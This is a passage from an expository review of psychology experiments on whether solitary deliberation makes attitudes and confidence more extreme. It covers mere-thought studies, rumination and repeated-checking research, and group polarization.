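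Attitudes became more extreme in 52% of cases after thinking and in 39% after distraction. This modest difference came almost entirely from the four-adjective cards, on which ratings moved 0.53 points further from neutral after thinking and 0.34 points back towards neutral after distraction. With eight adjectives, ratings in both groups moved slightly back towards neutral. Some movement in that direction is expected, because the experimenters chose cards with fairly strong first ratings, and some of those ratings were probably strong by chance. The difference between the groups is therefore the useful measure, and on the four-adjective cards it was 0.87 points on a scale 14 points long.

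Polarization increased with thinking time, at least for the first few minutes. Tesser and Conlee (1975) varied how long people had to think, and Gladding reports that polarization rose steadily between 30 and 90 seconds and rose more between 90 and 180.

The statistical evidence in Tesser and Cowan is not very strong. The overall difference only just reached significance, on a measure that recorded whether an attitude had become more extreme but not by how much. Tesser and Cowan preferred this measure because it had detected the effect more reliably in earlier experiments. They also recorded how much people liked a stranger, not how sure people were of their opinion.

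### Three explanations

Tesser's own explanation was that thinking makes a person's beliefs consistent with one another. According to Gladding, this can happen when people add beliefs that fit the attitude, reinterpret ambiguous ones, or discount those that don't fit. For example, someone who dislikes a "blunt, tense" stranger might decide he is probably also rude to waiters. In the 1973 experiment, people who had thought about their partner listed more thoughts that matched their attitude than distracted people did, and about as many that went against it.

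Tesser and Cowan predicted the difference between their two sets of cards on this basis, since four adjectives leave more room for invention than eight. But the number of thoughts participants wrote down didn't differ between any of the groups. Tesser and Cowan blamed the measure, because participants had unlimited time to write and the distracted ones could catch up. That is reasonable, but their data still don't directly support the main link in the explanation. They also raised another possible explanation, that distraction makes people forget the reasons for their attitude. In that case, the groups would differ mainly because distracted people's attitudes faded, and thinking would have had little effect. They thought this less likely because people tend to forget the facts that don't fit their view.

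Thinking about a subject tends to make people's attitudes more extreme when they already know something about it. *A Little Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing* (Lu, 2015) describes an experiment in which thinking made women's attitudes more extreme about women's fashion but not about football, and men's more extreme about football but not about women's fashion. Lu also suggests that people extrapolate from the moderate faults they know about to worse ones they have never observed, and later mistake the extrapolation for something they learned. If that is right, people can think about a subject without learning anything new and still feel that they know more facts about it.

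Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992), in *Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Extremity*, suspected that people thinking about a topic may silently repeat their verdict on it, and that repetition alone might make the verdict more extreme. They had 150 students give their opinions on issues such as nuclear power and animal rights, on some issues once and on others up to six times. Repetition made the final rating more extreme when the earlier answers were choices between two words, such as "good" and "bad", but not when they were ratings on a nine-point scale, perhaps because people remembered the number they had given. The difference between the two formats was only marginally reliable. In a second experiment, repetition had the same effect when people spoke their opinions aloud in their own words. Downing and colleagues acknowledge having no direct evidence that people rehearse their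 verdicts while thinking.

*Real or Artifact?* (Norris, 2011) is more useful for studying overconfidence because it also measured confidence. Participants judged colours three, five or eight times, and in both experiments their confidence rose with repetition. In the second experiment, repetition made judgements more extreme on a numerical scale but not on a scale of actual colour shades. Norris concludes that people used the ends of the numerical scale partly to express how sure they felt. Some of what the older experiments recorded as extreme attitudes may therefore have been confidence. If so, those experiments would be stronger evidence that thinking raises confidence than they first appear, but they still couldn't show overconfidence.

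The third explanation concerns how far people trust their own thoughts. *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect* (Tormala, Leone and Clarkson, 2011) reports three experiments in which confidence in one's thoughts helped to account for the effect of time on attitudes, beyond the traditional explanation. It also accounted for why attitudes became less extreme when people had too much time and struggled to come up with further thoughts. This fits the experiment Koriat cites, in which having to list more reasons lowered people's confidence.

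All three explanations could be partly right, but they predict different effects of long deliberation. If repetition drives the effect, an evening of thought should produce a larger one than three minutes. If the effect depends on how easily thoughts come, it should peak and then decline once the person runs out of them. People in the experiments thought for only minutes, so the results may not apply to someone who thinks about a decision for a week.

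### When thinking moderates an attitude

The effect is weaker when people can see what they are thinking about. In a 1976 experiment that Gladding describes, Tesser had people think about paintings with pictures of them either in the room or out of sight. Attitudes became more extreme in both groups than in a distracted group, but less so when people could look at the pictures. A picture contains no new information for someone who has already seen it, but it limits what they can plausibly imagine about the painting.

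Examining where a feeling comes from can also weaken it. Gladding describes another experiment in which people who had to focus on and explain their fear of public speaking were less afraid during a short speech than people who had simply thought about speaking. The evidence on analysing one's reasons for an attitude is less consistent. In *Message-induced polarization and depolarization through the emotional, authoritarian, and rational justification* (2005), Min assigned 204 people to think freely about alcohol or non-organic food, to analyse their reasons, or to do a distracting task. On a multi-question scale, free thought made attitudes slightly more extreme and analysing reasons made them slightly less so. On single-question scales, both kinds of thinking had the same effect, and its direction in women depended on whether they had first done another exercise. Min could not rule out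 an accident of sampling or measurement.

A better-known experiment from 2013 reported that people became more moderate about political policies after trying to explain how the policies would work. According to Double, Pinkus and colleagues (2026), in *Rating our certainty*, three preregistered attempts to replicate it closely have since failed. (In a preregistered study, researchers commit to their hypotheses and methods before they collect the data.)

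People's motives also affect how thinking changes their attitudes. People who worry about being wrong dwell more on thoughts that contradict their attitude. They may then become more moderate if they accept those thoughts, or more extreme if they refute them. Vaughan-Johnston, Fabrigar and colleagues (2022), in *Desired attitudes guide actual attitude change*, argue that people's attitudes move towards the ones they would like to have. Someone who dislikes a new colleague but would rather not could think her way to a milder view. So the mere-thought effect, in which solitary thought hardens opinions, is a tendency with several known exceptions.

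### Confidence and accuracy in logic problems

The most direct test of the hypothesis used syllogisms, which have right answers. A typical problem might have the premises "all surgeons are tired people" and "some tired people are parents", and the conclusion "some surgeons are parents". The conclusion is tempting because it is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises, because the tired parents might all be non-surgeons.

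In two experiments, Shynkaruk and Thompson (2006) had participants judge whether conclusions were valid and rate their confidence, first quickly and then again after more thought. Confidence rose with the extra time, but accuracy changed little. Participants were also more confident when a conclusion was clearly believable or clearly unbelievable than when it was neutral, even though they were no more accurate on believable problems than on neutral ones. In both experiments, confidence had little or no correlation with accuracy. Shynkaruk and Thompson took this to mean that people decide quickly using superficial cues and then use slower reasoning to justify the decision.

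The hypothesis predicts this pattern, which is a clear example of what Rahnev calls a confidence-accuracy dissociation. The pattern is also consistent with Koriat's model, in which people are more confident in answers that most others also choose. More confident people tend to be more accurate on syllogisms that most people get right, but less accurate on those that most people get wrong.

The design leaves two other explanations for the rise in confidence, though. Participants answered each problem twice, and Norris's colour experiments suggest that giving a judgement again raises confidence even if nobody asks for further thought. Participants also had to rush their first answer, which may have made them less sure than usual, and their confidence may then have returned to its normal level. An experiment could separate these possibilities by adding one group that answers once at its own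 pace and another that gives its second answer immediately after the first.

### Deliberating about medical treatment

Patients often receive a decision aid, such as a leaflet or website that explains the treatment options and may include exercises for weighing them. Its designers usually assume that patients should deliberate carefully once they know the facts. *Trust in deliberation* (Scherer, de Vries and colleagues, 2015) tested that assumption in three experiments. Participants made a hypothetical medical decision either intuitively or using one of several deliberative strategies.

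The first experiment tested the prediction that deliberation would make people more confident without changing what they chose. Deliberation made people feel better about their decision and how they had reached it, even when they chose what they would have chosen intuitively.

The second experiment compared two possible causes. One was effort justification, in which people value a thing more because they worked hard for it. The effort of deliberating might itself have made a decision feel sound. The other was confirmation bias, in which people use deliberation to collect support for the option they already prefer. The results favoured confirmation bias.

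The third experiment matters most here because one of the options was objectively bad. Scherer and colleagues predicted that deliberation would make people more confident in poor decisions, and people who had deliberated did feel better about their decision even when it was a bad one.

The experiments don't measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in percentage points, because the decisions were hypothetical and feeling good about a decision is different from giving a probability that it is right. But they do show that increased satisfaction isn't evidence that a decision aid works. Feeling settled may help a patient who has already chosen a treatment, but a patient who can still change a poor choice would be better off with some doubt.

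### Confirmation bias without an opponent

Confirmation bias can affect a person thinking alone when she searches her memory, when she interprets what she finds, and when she decides how hard to question it. The last is easy to miss because questioning evidence feels like rigour. Lu cites research on gamblers, who explain away their losses but not their wins. They get clear and frequent feedback, but explaining away the losses removes much of its effect.

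In the classic experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) had students who were for or against the death penalty read about two invented studies, one finding that it deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. Both sides judged the study that agreed with them to be better done. This tendency to accept agreeable evidence and find fault with the rest is called biased assimilation, and Lu lists replications on attitudes to homosexuality, mental illness and scientific information. The students also said that reading the studies had made them more convinced of their original position, so the same mixed evidence had apparently increased the disagreement between the two sides.

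Part of this isn't a bias at all. Suppose a woman is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder. She thinks any given study has a 70% chance of being sound, in which case it gets the right answer, and that a flawed study's answer is no better than a coin toss. If a study finds no deterrence, the probability that it is sound is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.2}{0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5} \approx 0.48$$

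The same calculation gives 0.79 for a study that does find deterrence. She is right to think more highly of the study that agrees with her, just as she would be right to suspect a thermometer that shows 40°C in the snow.

However, reading both studies should leave her 80% sure, as she was before, because the favourable study multiplies her odds by 5.67 and the unfavourable one divides them by 5.67. If she instead rejects the unfavourable study as flawed and counts only the favourable one, she ends up 96% sure. She has then used her belief to dismiss the evidence against it, and used the remaining evidence to strengthen that belief. Unequal scrutiny can be reasonable, but given her starting assumptions, it is not reasonable to become more convinced after reading two equally good studies on opposite sides.

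It is doubtful that people really become more convinced. *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, a study of opinions about violent video games, points out that Lord, Ross and Lepper asked students how they thought their attitudes had changed but never measured the attitudes afterwards. Later researchers found the same effect when they asked people to report their own change, but not when they compared actual attitudes before and after. Any change they measured was towards moderation. So people may feel they have become more committed when their position hasn't moved.

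Later studies of political arguments also give little reason to expect that people routinely harden their views when they meet the other side's case. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* describes the evidence that such exposure makes attitudes more extreme as mixed, and reports few such effects in its own experiment. The question is not settled, and Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, call it "a long-standing debate". They use experiments tailored to the issues each participant cares about most, where defensive reasoning should be strongest.

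These experiments all give people something new to read, so they test deliberation without feedback only indirectly. A person thinking from memory alone has to supply the other side's case herself. That could make the bias worse, since she may never think of the best objection, or milder, since nobody is attacking her. People can also show the bias when they have no cause to defend. *Rational inference strategies and the genesis of polarization and extremism* notes that opinions can polarize even about perceptual stimuli with no political content.

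### When deliberation improves answers

Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, found in a preregistered experiment that slower decisions were better. They gave 128 people 60 choices between two stocks. For each choice, a table showed what four experts predicted for each stock and how often each expert had been right. They told one group to decide intuitively and as fast as possible, and the other to take their time and reflect.

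In one of the tasks, the first expert recommended both stocks. A second, who was right 87% of the time, preferred stock A, while two others, right 76% and 60% of the time, preferred stock B. Counting experts favours B by two to one. If each percentage is the chance that the expert's preferred stock is the better one, the second expert's preference gives odds of about 6.7 to 1 for A, and the other two together give odds of 4.75 to 1 for B. A therefore has about a 58% chance of being the better stock.

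People who deliberated chose the statistically better stock more often, but Forst and Glöckner found no sign that they had switched to explicit step-by-step calculation. In both groups, most people best fit a model in which the evidence and the options reinforce or inhibit each other until they form a coherent picture. In that model, confidence depends on how far one option ends up ahead of the other. More of this process led to better choices here, although seeking coherence can also produce false certainty. It probably helped because all the relevant evidence was on the screen with its reliability marked, so the coherent picture was usually also the right one.

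Deliberation also made people better at judging news. In *Fake News, Fast and Slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) showed headlines to 1,635 people. Some answered twice, first under time pressure while holding something else in memory, then with no constraints. This group believed false headlines less the second time, and their belief in true ones didn't fall. A separate group that answered only once, without constraints, also believed fewer false headlines than the hurried participants did, so answering twice can't explain the improvement.

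The experiment also tested motivated reasoning, the idea that people reason to reach conclusions they want. The gap between the political sides was the same in quick and slow answers, whereas motivated reasoning predicts that more time would make partisans more willing to believe headlines that flatter their side. This is strong evidence against the view that deliberation mainly serves partisanship, at least for headlines. Accuracy improved with deliberation, but confidence may have risen by more.

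Results for conspiracy theories were less clear. *Does deliberation decrease belief in conspiracies?* (2022) asked people to judge conspiracist and ordinary explanations of events. Deliberation had no effect among 1,028 participants who judged well-known conspiracy theories. Among 1,000 participants who judged obscure ones, it made beliefs more accurate, but only for people who began with a strong leaning for or against conspiracies in general.

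One explanation is that analytic thinking makes new claims fit better with what a person already believes, whether or not those beliefs are true. That could account for the first study, because people have usually made up their minds about famous theories long before the experiment. It fits the second study less well. If thinking only brought judgements into line with prior beliefs, people with a strong conspiracist mindset should have become less accurate, but they became more accurate. People in the middle, who had the weakest general view to defend, gained nothing. Fit with prior beliefs is probably part of the explanation, but not all of it.

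### Slow thinking compared with normal thinking

Most of these experiments compare slow answers with rushed ones, so a difference could mean that thinking longer helps or that hurrying hurts. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, separated these explanations by adding a control group that worked at its own pace. In a preregistered experiment, 1,706 people answered problems on which intuition tends to be wrong. In the best-known problem, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student concerned with social justice. Most rank "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", although it can't be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

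Fast thinking clearly made people less accurate than the control group. Slow thinking may have made them slightly more accurate, but the evidence was inconclusive. The difference in accuracy between fast and slow thinking was about as large as that between people who scored one point apart on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three questions with tempting wrong answers.

In the headline experiment, the unhurried group did better than the rushed one. This shows that a few seconds of ordinary thought help, but not that someone who has already read a headline at normal speed would judge it better after another ten minutes of thought. The hypothesis is mostly about this longer deliberation, which seems to improve accuracy only slightly.

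### What separates helpful thinking from reassurance

One difference is whether the person knows a method that works. Lawson and colleagues tested for this knowledge with easier questions, such as whether a staircase is more likely to have five steps or to have five steps and a carpet. Someone who gets this wrong lacks the rule needed for the Linda problem, and thinking longer about that problem may only mean applying the wrong method more carefully. Knowing the relevant rule helped explain who answered correctly, beyond the effects of speed and thinking style.

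That could be why the syllogism and stock experiments had different results. Most people have never learned a reliable procedure for testing syllogisms, so with extra time they can do little except look again at a conclusion that already seemed right. But people can weigh four experts fairly well without training, and a second look can catch a misread plus or minus sign. This comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments differ in many other ways.

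Keeping the evidence in view probably helps too. The stocks table couldn't change while people thought about it, and attitudes toward the paintings changed less when the paintings stayed in the room. In the mere-thought experiments with index cards, people handed back the card before they started thinking, so they had only their own impression of the stranger to work with. Someone thinking back on an old argument with a friend likewise has only their own impression of what happened.

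It may also matter whether the question has a factual answer. In three experiments with 200 people each, Double and colleagues had people rate paintings or statements about the world, and asked only half of them how confident they were after each response. On a scale from −10 to +10, people who had to rate their confidence gave more extreme answers about how much they liked a painting (typically about 5.1 points from the midpoint, against 4.7 for the others) and whether they agreed with general claims about people and society (6.5 against 6.1). But when people estimated when a painting was made, rating their confidence made their estimates less extreme (4.7 against 5.0).

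The people who rated their confidence were more cautious in dating the paintings but not significantly more accurate. They missed by 97 years on average, against 102 for the rest. Double and colleagues suggest that asking people how confident they are leads them to stand by a preference but doubt an estimate. The three statistically significant differences were small and only just reached significance, so they need replicating. If they hold up, they complicate experiments like Shynkaruk and Thompson's, because repeatedly asking people how sure they are may change the judgements researchers are trying to measure.

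## Clinical studies of rumination and repeated checking

Some people go over the same worry for months. Clinical psychologists have studied this habit because it often accompanies depression, anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Their findings seem to conflict. Depressed people who dwell on the future tend to be very sure that it will go badly, but habitual ruminators are less sure than others of their own plans, and people who repeatedly check a stove come to distrust their memory. Few of these studies compared beliefs with a right answer. The main exceptions are the checking experiments and a study of how long people take to rate their confidence.

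### How psychologists define and study rumination

The psychologist Susan Nolen-Hoeksema defined rumination as repeatedly focusing on the meaning, causes and consequences of one's mood. *Can't Quite Commit* (Ward, Lyubomirsky and colleagues, 2003), which she co-wrote, gives the example of someone who keeps asking, "What if I don't snap out of this quickly?"

The usual measure of rumination is the Ruminative Responses Scale. Its short version lists ten responses to low mood, such as "think about how passive and unmotivated you feel", and people rate how often they do each one, from 1 (almost never) to 4 (almost always). Some items on the scale closely resemble symptoms of depression, so a high score may partly reflect depression. *Rumination Reconsidered* (Treynor, Gonzalez and Nolen-Hoeksema, 2003) presents a version without these items and finds that it measures two things, brooding and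 reflective pondering, which relate differently to depression.

To induce rumination, experimenters ask people to focus on how they feel, how their lives are going and what they expect of the future. A comparison group thinks about something pleasant or neutral. The rumination instructions contain nothing negative, and they don't make people in a normal mood gloomier. But people who are already low recall more bad memories, judge themselves more harshly and expect worse of the future than equally low people in the comparison group. Ward and colleagues explain that a low mood brings sad memories to mind more easily, so someone who keeps asking why she is depressed comes up with depressing answers.

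In a 1993 experiment, depressed people who ruminated believed they were gaining more insight into their problems than distracted people did. But the insights that ruminators commonly produced seemed negative and ineffectual, so their feeling that the thinking had helped was poor evidence that it had.

These experiments share a weakness with the mere-thought experiments. If distraction cheers people up, ruminators will look pessimistic by comparison even if rumination has no effect. Also, experimenters assign the thinking task but don't assign depression, so some other difference between depressed and non-depressed participants could explain why only the depressed ones respond to the task.

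### Certainty about a bad future

Susan Andersen and her colleagues proposed that people become hopeless when they reach "depressive predictive certainty", which is complete certainty that bad things will happen to them and good things won't. Matuza, Shikh and colleagues (2023) write in *Induced optimism to lessen hopelessness-related cognitions among young adults at risk* that, in Andersen's theory, people become this certain through rehearsal. Someone who has gone over her future failures hundreds of times expects to fail without having to work out whether she will.

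In 1992, Andersen's group asked people whether good and bad events would happen to them, sometimes while they did a second mental task. People with many depressive symptoms predicted more bad events and fewer good ones. The second task did not make them less efficient, which is what one would expect if they had practised the answers. A later study with a similar method found that such people also ruminated more about a recent bad event.

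Koriat's work suggests that people take ease as a sign of being right, but a quick answer isn't necessarily a confident one. Studies that measure certainty directly are mostly correlational. In *Rumination and pessimistic certainty as mediators*, Krajniak, Miranda and Wheeler followed 143 young adults for two to three years but measured rumination and certainty at the same follow-up, so the study can't show whether rumination makes people certain of a bad future or people who are certain of one think about it more.

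In *Induced optimism as mental rehearsal to decrease depressive predictive certainty*, Miranda, Weierich, Andersen and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 170 people either to practise making optimistic predictions about events or to judge whether the phrases describing those events contained an adjective. In this kind of task, the experimenters choose mostly good events that are likely ("get some rest") and bad ones that are unlikely ("be the cause of a world war"), so that people keep answering yes to the good events and no to the bad ones. Practice made people's predictions more optimistic overall, but it reduced depressive certainty only in people with moderate to severe symptoms, and it didn't improve mood.

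Matuza and colleagues extended the practice to three weekly sessions with 134 people. Hopelessness fell slightly more in the practice group, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The researchers left certainty out of the analysis because the two groups had differed on it from the start. The experimental evidence that rehearsal changes certainty therefore comes mainly from the 2017 study, which shows that practising optimism can weaken pessimistic certainty but does not show that rumination creates it.

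It is also unclear how much of this certainty is overconfidence. Some of the pessimism may be accurate. In one study that Ward and colleagues cite, ruminators reported a greater increase in stressful events over a year than other people did, even after the researchers allowed for depressed mood. But Coppersmith and colleagues (2024) describe a study in which people with clinical depression predicted that they would be much sadder than they turned out to be. Dolan (2026), in *Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias*, reports similar evidence of undue pessimism about good events. The evidence is less clear for bad events. Kosnes notes in *Implicit measurement of positive and negative future thinking* that studies disagree about whether depressed people rate bad events as more likely than other people do. Overestimating future sadness is a bias, but it doesn't by itself show overconfidence.

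### Ruminators' doubts about their own plans

Ward and colleagues expected ruminators to stay unsure of a decision even after a lot of thought. For their first study, they recruited 70 students who had scored in the top or bottom tenth on the rumination scale. Each student had about five minutes to propose a new university housing system on video, then rated the plan on seven-point scales. Ruminators gave their plans a slightly lower combined score for satisfaction, confidence, commitment and readiness (4.43 against 4.63). The difference came entirely from students who lived off campus, among whom ruminators averaged 3.89 and the others 4.54. Ten of the 35 ruminators mentioned needing more time to work on the plan, compared with one of the 35 others.

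In the second study, 69 students were asked to redesign the curriculum, and the difference was clearer, 4.09 against 4.73. Judges who didn't know which students were ruminators also thought the ruminators sounded less confident on tape. Differences in mood could explain the judges' impressions but not the students' own ratings.

These studies compare two kinds of people and did not vary how much they thought. The students had almost no time to prepare, so the results don't show that thinking for longer made any of them less confident. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty might cause rumination, or that each might increase the other. They also didn't assess how good the plans were. Earlier experiments had found that depressed people who ruminated came up with less effective solutions to complex personal problems. If the ruminators' plans were worse, their lower confidence was appropriate.

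In a 1999 experiment, by contrast, moderately depressed students assigned to ruminate were as confident as other groups in their solutions to their own problems, though they seemed less likely to act on them. Ward and colleagues suggest that those problems were simpler, such as spending too much money, and that the students may have solved them before. This could be right, but it is an after-the-fact explanation. Without it, there is little evidence here that rumination itself lowers confidence in a plan.

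### Checking the stove

The evidence on checking is much stronger, because experimenters assigned the repetition and scored people's memory. In *Repeated checking causes memory distrust*, Van den Hout and Kindt (2003) had healthy volunteers use a mouse to turn on, turn off and check three of the six rings on a virtual gas stove. The volunteers then said which rings they had been told to check and how sure they were. Half of them then checked the stove twenty more times while the others checked virtual light bulbs, and everyone took a final test on the stove. Those who had kept checking the stove remembered as accurately as before, but they were much less confident in their memory, which also felt less vivid and detailed.

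The result held in three experiments with about 40 people each. The third left out the opening test, in case it had prompted the light-bulb group to pay attention at the end. Radomsky, Gilchrist and Dussault (2006), in *Repeated checking really does cause memory distrust*, repeated the experiment with 50 students and a real stove.

*OCD-like checking in the lab* (van den Hout, van Dis and colleagues, 2017), a meta-analysis of 28 such experiments, found that checking the same thing repeatedly lowered confidence by 0.89 standard deviations relative to checking something else. It also lowered accuracy by 0.34 standard deviations in the 17 experiments with usable figures, though only three of those had detected the loss individually. People's growing doubt therefore has some basis, but the loss of accuracy looks too small to explain the fall in confidence.

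In these experiments, however, accuracy means only remembering which rings one was told to check, whereas someone worried about a fire wants to know what she did. In a new experiment with 88 students, van den Hout and colleagues recorded both. Around 85% remembered their instructions correctly, but fewer than half had checked exactly the items they were told to. They were about as careless before the repetition as after it, so carelessness doesn't explain why their confidence fell.

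Van den Hout and Kindt argue that checking becomes automatic. As the stove grows familiar, people notice less of how it looks, remember the latest check less vividly, and doubt it because the memory is faint. In the new experiment, people did get faster over roughly the first ten checks before levelling off. The distrust seems fairly specific to memory. Dek, van den Hout and colleagues (2010), in *Repeated checking causes distrust in memory but not in attention and perception*, found that 70 healthy people who had checked repeatedly still trusted what they saw.

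The experiments on repeated checking show that a person can repeatedly gather good evidence and end up less sure of having done so. The hypothesis that deliberation without feedback causes overconfidence predicts the opposite, but these experiments don't test it directly, because anyone who looks at a stove receives outside evidence each time. The finding may not apply to someone who only thinks about the stove from bed.

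### Reflection time, anxiety and gender

Katyal and Fleming (2026), in *Gender and anxiety reveal distinct computational sources of underconfidence*, studied how confidence changes in the seconds after a choice. They pooled four online experiments from two earlier papers, with 1,447 participants after exclusions. In each trial, participants chose between two options, such as which of two groups contained more dots or which of two objects they had just seen. They then rated their confidence without being told whether they were right.

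Anxious people were less confident than others, and the difference was larger among people who took longer to rate their confidence. Women were less confident than men, but this difference was smaller among people who took longer and disappeared among those who took longest.

Katyal and Fleming explain the two patterns with a drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold and triggers a choice. Evidence then keeps building up until the person rates her confidence. In simplified form,

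$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m(x-a)}}$$

where $x$ is the evidence for the choice, $a$ is how much evidence the person demands before feeling sure, and $m$ is how steeply confidence rises with evidence. Someone can be underconfident because she demands more evidence or because the evidence she adds after choosing is biased against her.

These two causes have different effects over time. Suppose $m$ is 1, $x$ starts at zero, and evidence for a correct choice grows by 0.5 a second. A person with $a$ at zero is 62% confident after one second and 82% confident after three. Someone who demands 0.5 more evidence is 50% confident after one second and 73% after three, so the gap narrows from 12 points to 9. If a negative bias instead cancels all the new evidence, confidence stays at 50% and the gap widens from 12 points to 32. When Katyal and Fleming fitted the full model, they found that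 women demanded more evidence than men. Anxious people also demanded more, and the evidence they accumulated was biased against their own performance.

The study doesn't show that longer reflection raised any particular woman's confidence or lowered any anxious person's, because people chose how long to take and those who took longer may have differed in other ways. When the four experiments were analysed individually, the anxiety pattern was statistically significant in two and the gender pattern in only one. Although the tasks had right answers, "underconfident" here means less confident than other people. If men were overconfident when they answered quickly, the gap may have narrowed partly because men became more realistic. Katyal and Fleming note that their advice to take more time also applies to men's relative overconfidence.

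An exploratory analysis found a pattern closer to the original hypothesis. People with more compulsive symptoms were overconfident relative to others, and the difference grew the longer they took. In the model, this pattern came partly from evidence biased in their own favour.

### Whether repetition strengthens whatever people rehearse

These findings may be compatible if repetition strengthens whatever a person rehearses. Someone who keeps imagining failure would become surer that her plan will fail and less sure that it will work, but these may be the same belief, since being 90% sure of failure means being 10% sure of success. Rumination would then appear to raise confidence in studies that measure how sure people are of failing, and to lower it in studies that measure how sure they are of succeeding.

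The optimism experiments support this idea, since practising favourable predictions made people's beliefs more favourable. The induced-rumination experiments also support it, because the same neutral instructions had bad effects only on people whose mood gave them negative things to think about. Katyal and Fleming's model fits too, because in it the bias in the evidence people accumulate determines whether time raises or lowers their confidence relative to other people's.

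Other results don't fit this explanation. It predicts lower confidence after rumination in the 1999 experiment on personal problems, which the experiment didn't find. *Why is rumination unhelpful in adolescents?* reports that whether young people were made to think abstractly, as ruminators tend to, or concretely had no significant effect on how many positive future events they could come up with. The checking experiments are the hardest to explain. People who have turned off a stove and confirmed it twenty times have rehearsed success, so they should trust their memory more. Repeating a thought may make it come to mind more easily, while repeating an action may make any single instance harder to recall. If so, the two need separate explanations.

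In a better test, researchers would randomly assign people to rehearse a good or a bad outcome for different lengths of time, then ask them how likely the outcome is and how much they trust their own judgement. If the idea is right, rehearsing failure should make the same people think failure is more likely and trust their own judgement less. The researchers would also have to record what actually happened.

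## Experiments on groups that talk among themselves

Experiments have found that when a small group talks without outside input, a member who has the right answer can pass it on to the rest. They have also found that if everyone starts with the same mistake, talking can make it feel better supported.

### The basic experiment

Moscovici and Zavalloni (1969), in *The Group as a Polarizer of Attitudes*, asked French students to rate statements about President de Gaulle and about Americans from −3 (disagree) to +3 (agree). The students rated each statement alone, discussed it in small groups until they agreed on a joint rating, then rated it alone again. Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude report in *Group-Induced Extremization* that the average rating of de Gaulle went from 0.90 before discussion to 1.18 after it, and the average rating of Americans from −0.61 to −1.09. The students' mild liking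 of de Gaulle and mild dislike of Americans both grew stronger, and the shift remained when they rated the statements alone at the end.

When people who lean the same way discuss an issue, their views tend to become more extreme, which psychologists call group polarization. More than 200 studies had reported it by 1995, according to *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (Brauer, Judd and Gliner, 1995). In one of the earliest, Myers and Bishop sorted people into more and less prejudiced groups and had them discuss race relations. On a scale from −9 to +9, the more prejudiced groups moved from −1.10 to −3.01 and the less prejudiced groups from 2.94 to 3.41, so the gap between them grew from about 4 points to 6.4. People who answered twice without a discussion did not shift.

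These averages can mislead because a group's average can become more extreme while its members become less extreme. Lamm and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical group of four people, whose positions are rated from −5 to +5, in which only the dissenter changes position.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Member A | +5 | +5 |
| Member B | +2 | +2 |
| Member C | +1 | +1 |
| Member D | −2 | 0 |
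| Group average | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Members' average distance from neutral | 2.5 | 2.0 |

Lamm and colleagues thought that minorities giving way to majorities explained much of the early evidence. This can't explain all of the evidence, since groups whose members all start on the same side polarize too. *Stubborn extremism as a potential pathway to group polarization* offers another simple mechanism, which is that if people with extreme opinions are harder to move, as member A is here, everyone else drifts towards them. Its simulations also show that recording opinions in a few categories, as most of these experiments did, exaggerates the increase in extremity.

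### Why like-minded groups move

One common explanation is that discussion exposes people to a one-sided pool of arguments. Suppose an issue has five equally strong arguments on each side, and four people who lean in favour each know three arguments for and one against. Together they might know all five arguments for and two against. A member who weighs everything she hears fairly will go from a net two arguments in favour to a net three, although the full set is even. It is reasonable for her to listen, since some of the arguments are new to her, but she overlooks that people who already leaned one way were likely to produce such a list. She will move further if she also counts an argument again each time someone repeats it.

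The other explanation is social comparison. People like to think they have a little more than the average amount of whatever quality their group admires. When they discover that others share their opinion more than they had thought, they take a more extreme position to stay above the average.

Each explanation has experimental support. Brauer and colleagues cite studies in which people polarized after reading new arguments without knowing what anyone else thought, and others in which people polarized after seeing only the distribution of other people's answers. In most discussions, both processes shift opinions in the same direction, so an ordinary polarization experiment can't separate their effects.

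*Depolarization of attitudes in groups* describes two experiments, with 455 students, that could distinguish between two explanations of group polarization. The experimenters formed groups in which about half the members favoured each side of an issue. The two halves should move further apart if people mainly compare themselves with those on their own side, but closer together if they mainly respond to arguments, because each half now hears the case it had been missing. They moved much closer together. The usual polarization also appeared, but it was small by comparison. The halves converged less on popular topics, as expected if people had already heard most of the arguments.

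This is good evidence that arguments matter more than comparison, though it depends on an assumption about whom people compare themselves with. Someone who compared herself with the whole room might also move towards the middle. Sanders and Baron argued in 1977 that comparison motivates people to shift and arguments make the shift easier. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* replies that arguments alone are enough.

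Brauer and colleagues suspected that some group polarization comes from members repeating their own opinions, which Downing and colleagues had already shown can make attitudes more extreme. They formed 35 groups of four students who agreed on five political issues, then had them talk in pairs for one minute at a time. A fixed schedule determined how often each student stated her opinion on an issue (zero to six times) and, separately, how often she heard someone else's (zero to five). Students' attitudes became more extreme on issues they had spoken about more often. The effect was stronger in groups whose members borrowed each other's arguments, and a second experiment confirmed this by instructing some groups to borrow and others not to.

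Part of what looks like social influence is therefore closer to the mere-thought effect. The group still has some effect of its own, because hearing a friend use your argument makes it seem sounder, even though she got it from you.

### Liberals in Boulder, conservatives in Colorado Springs

In the best-known study of ordinary citizens, *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) brought together 63 people from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. People met in small groups with others from their own city to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterward, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative.

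*When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports that discussion also sharply reduced the variety of opinion among the liberals and among the conservatives. The opinions people gave anonymously changed in the same way, so people weren't merely going along with the group in public.

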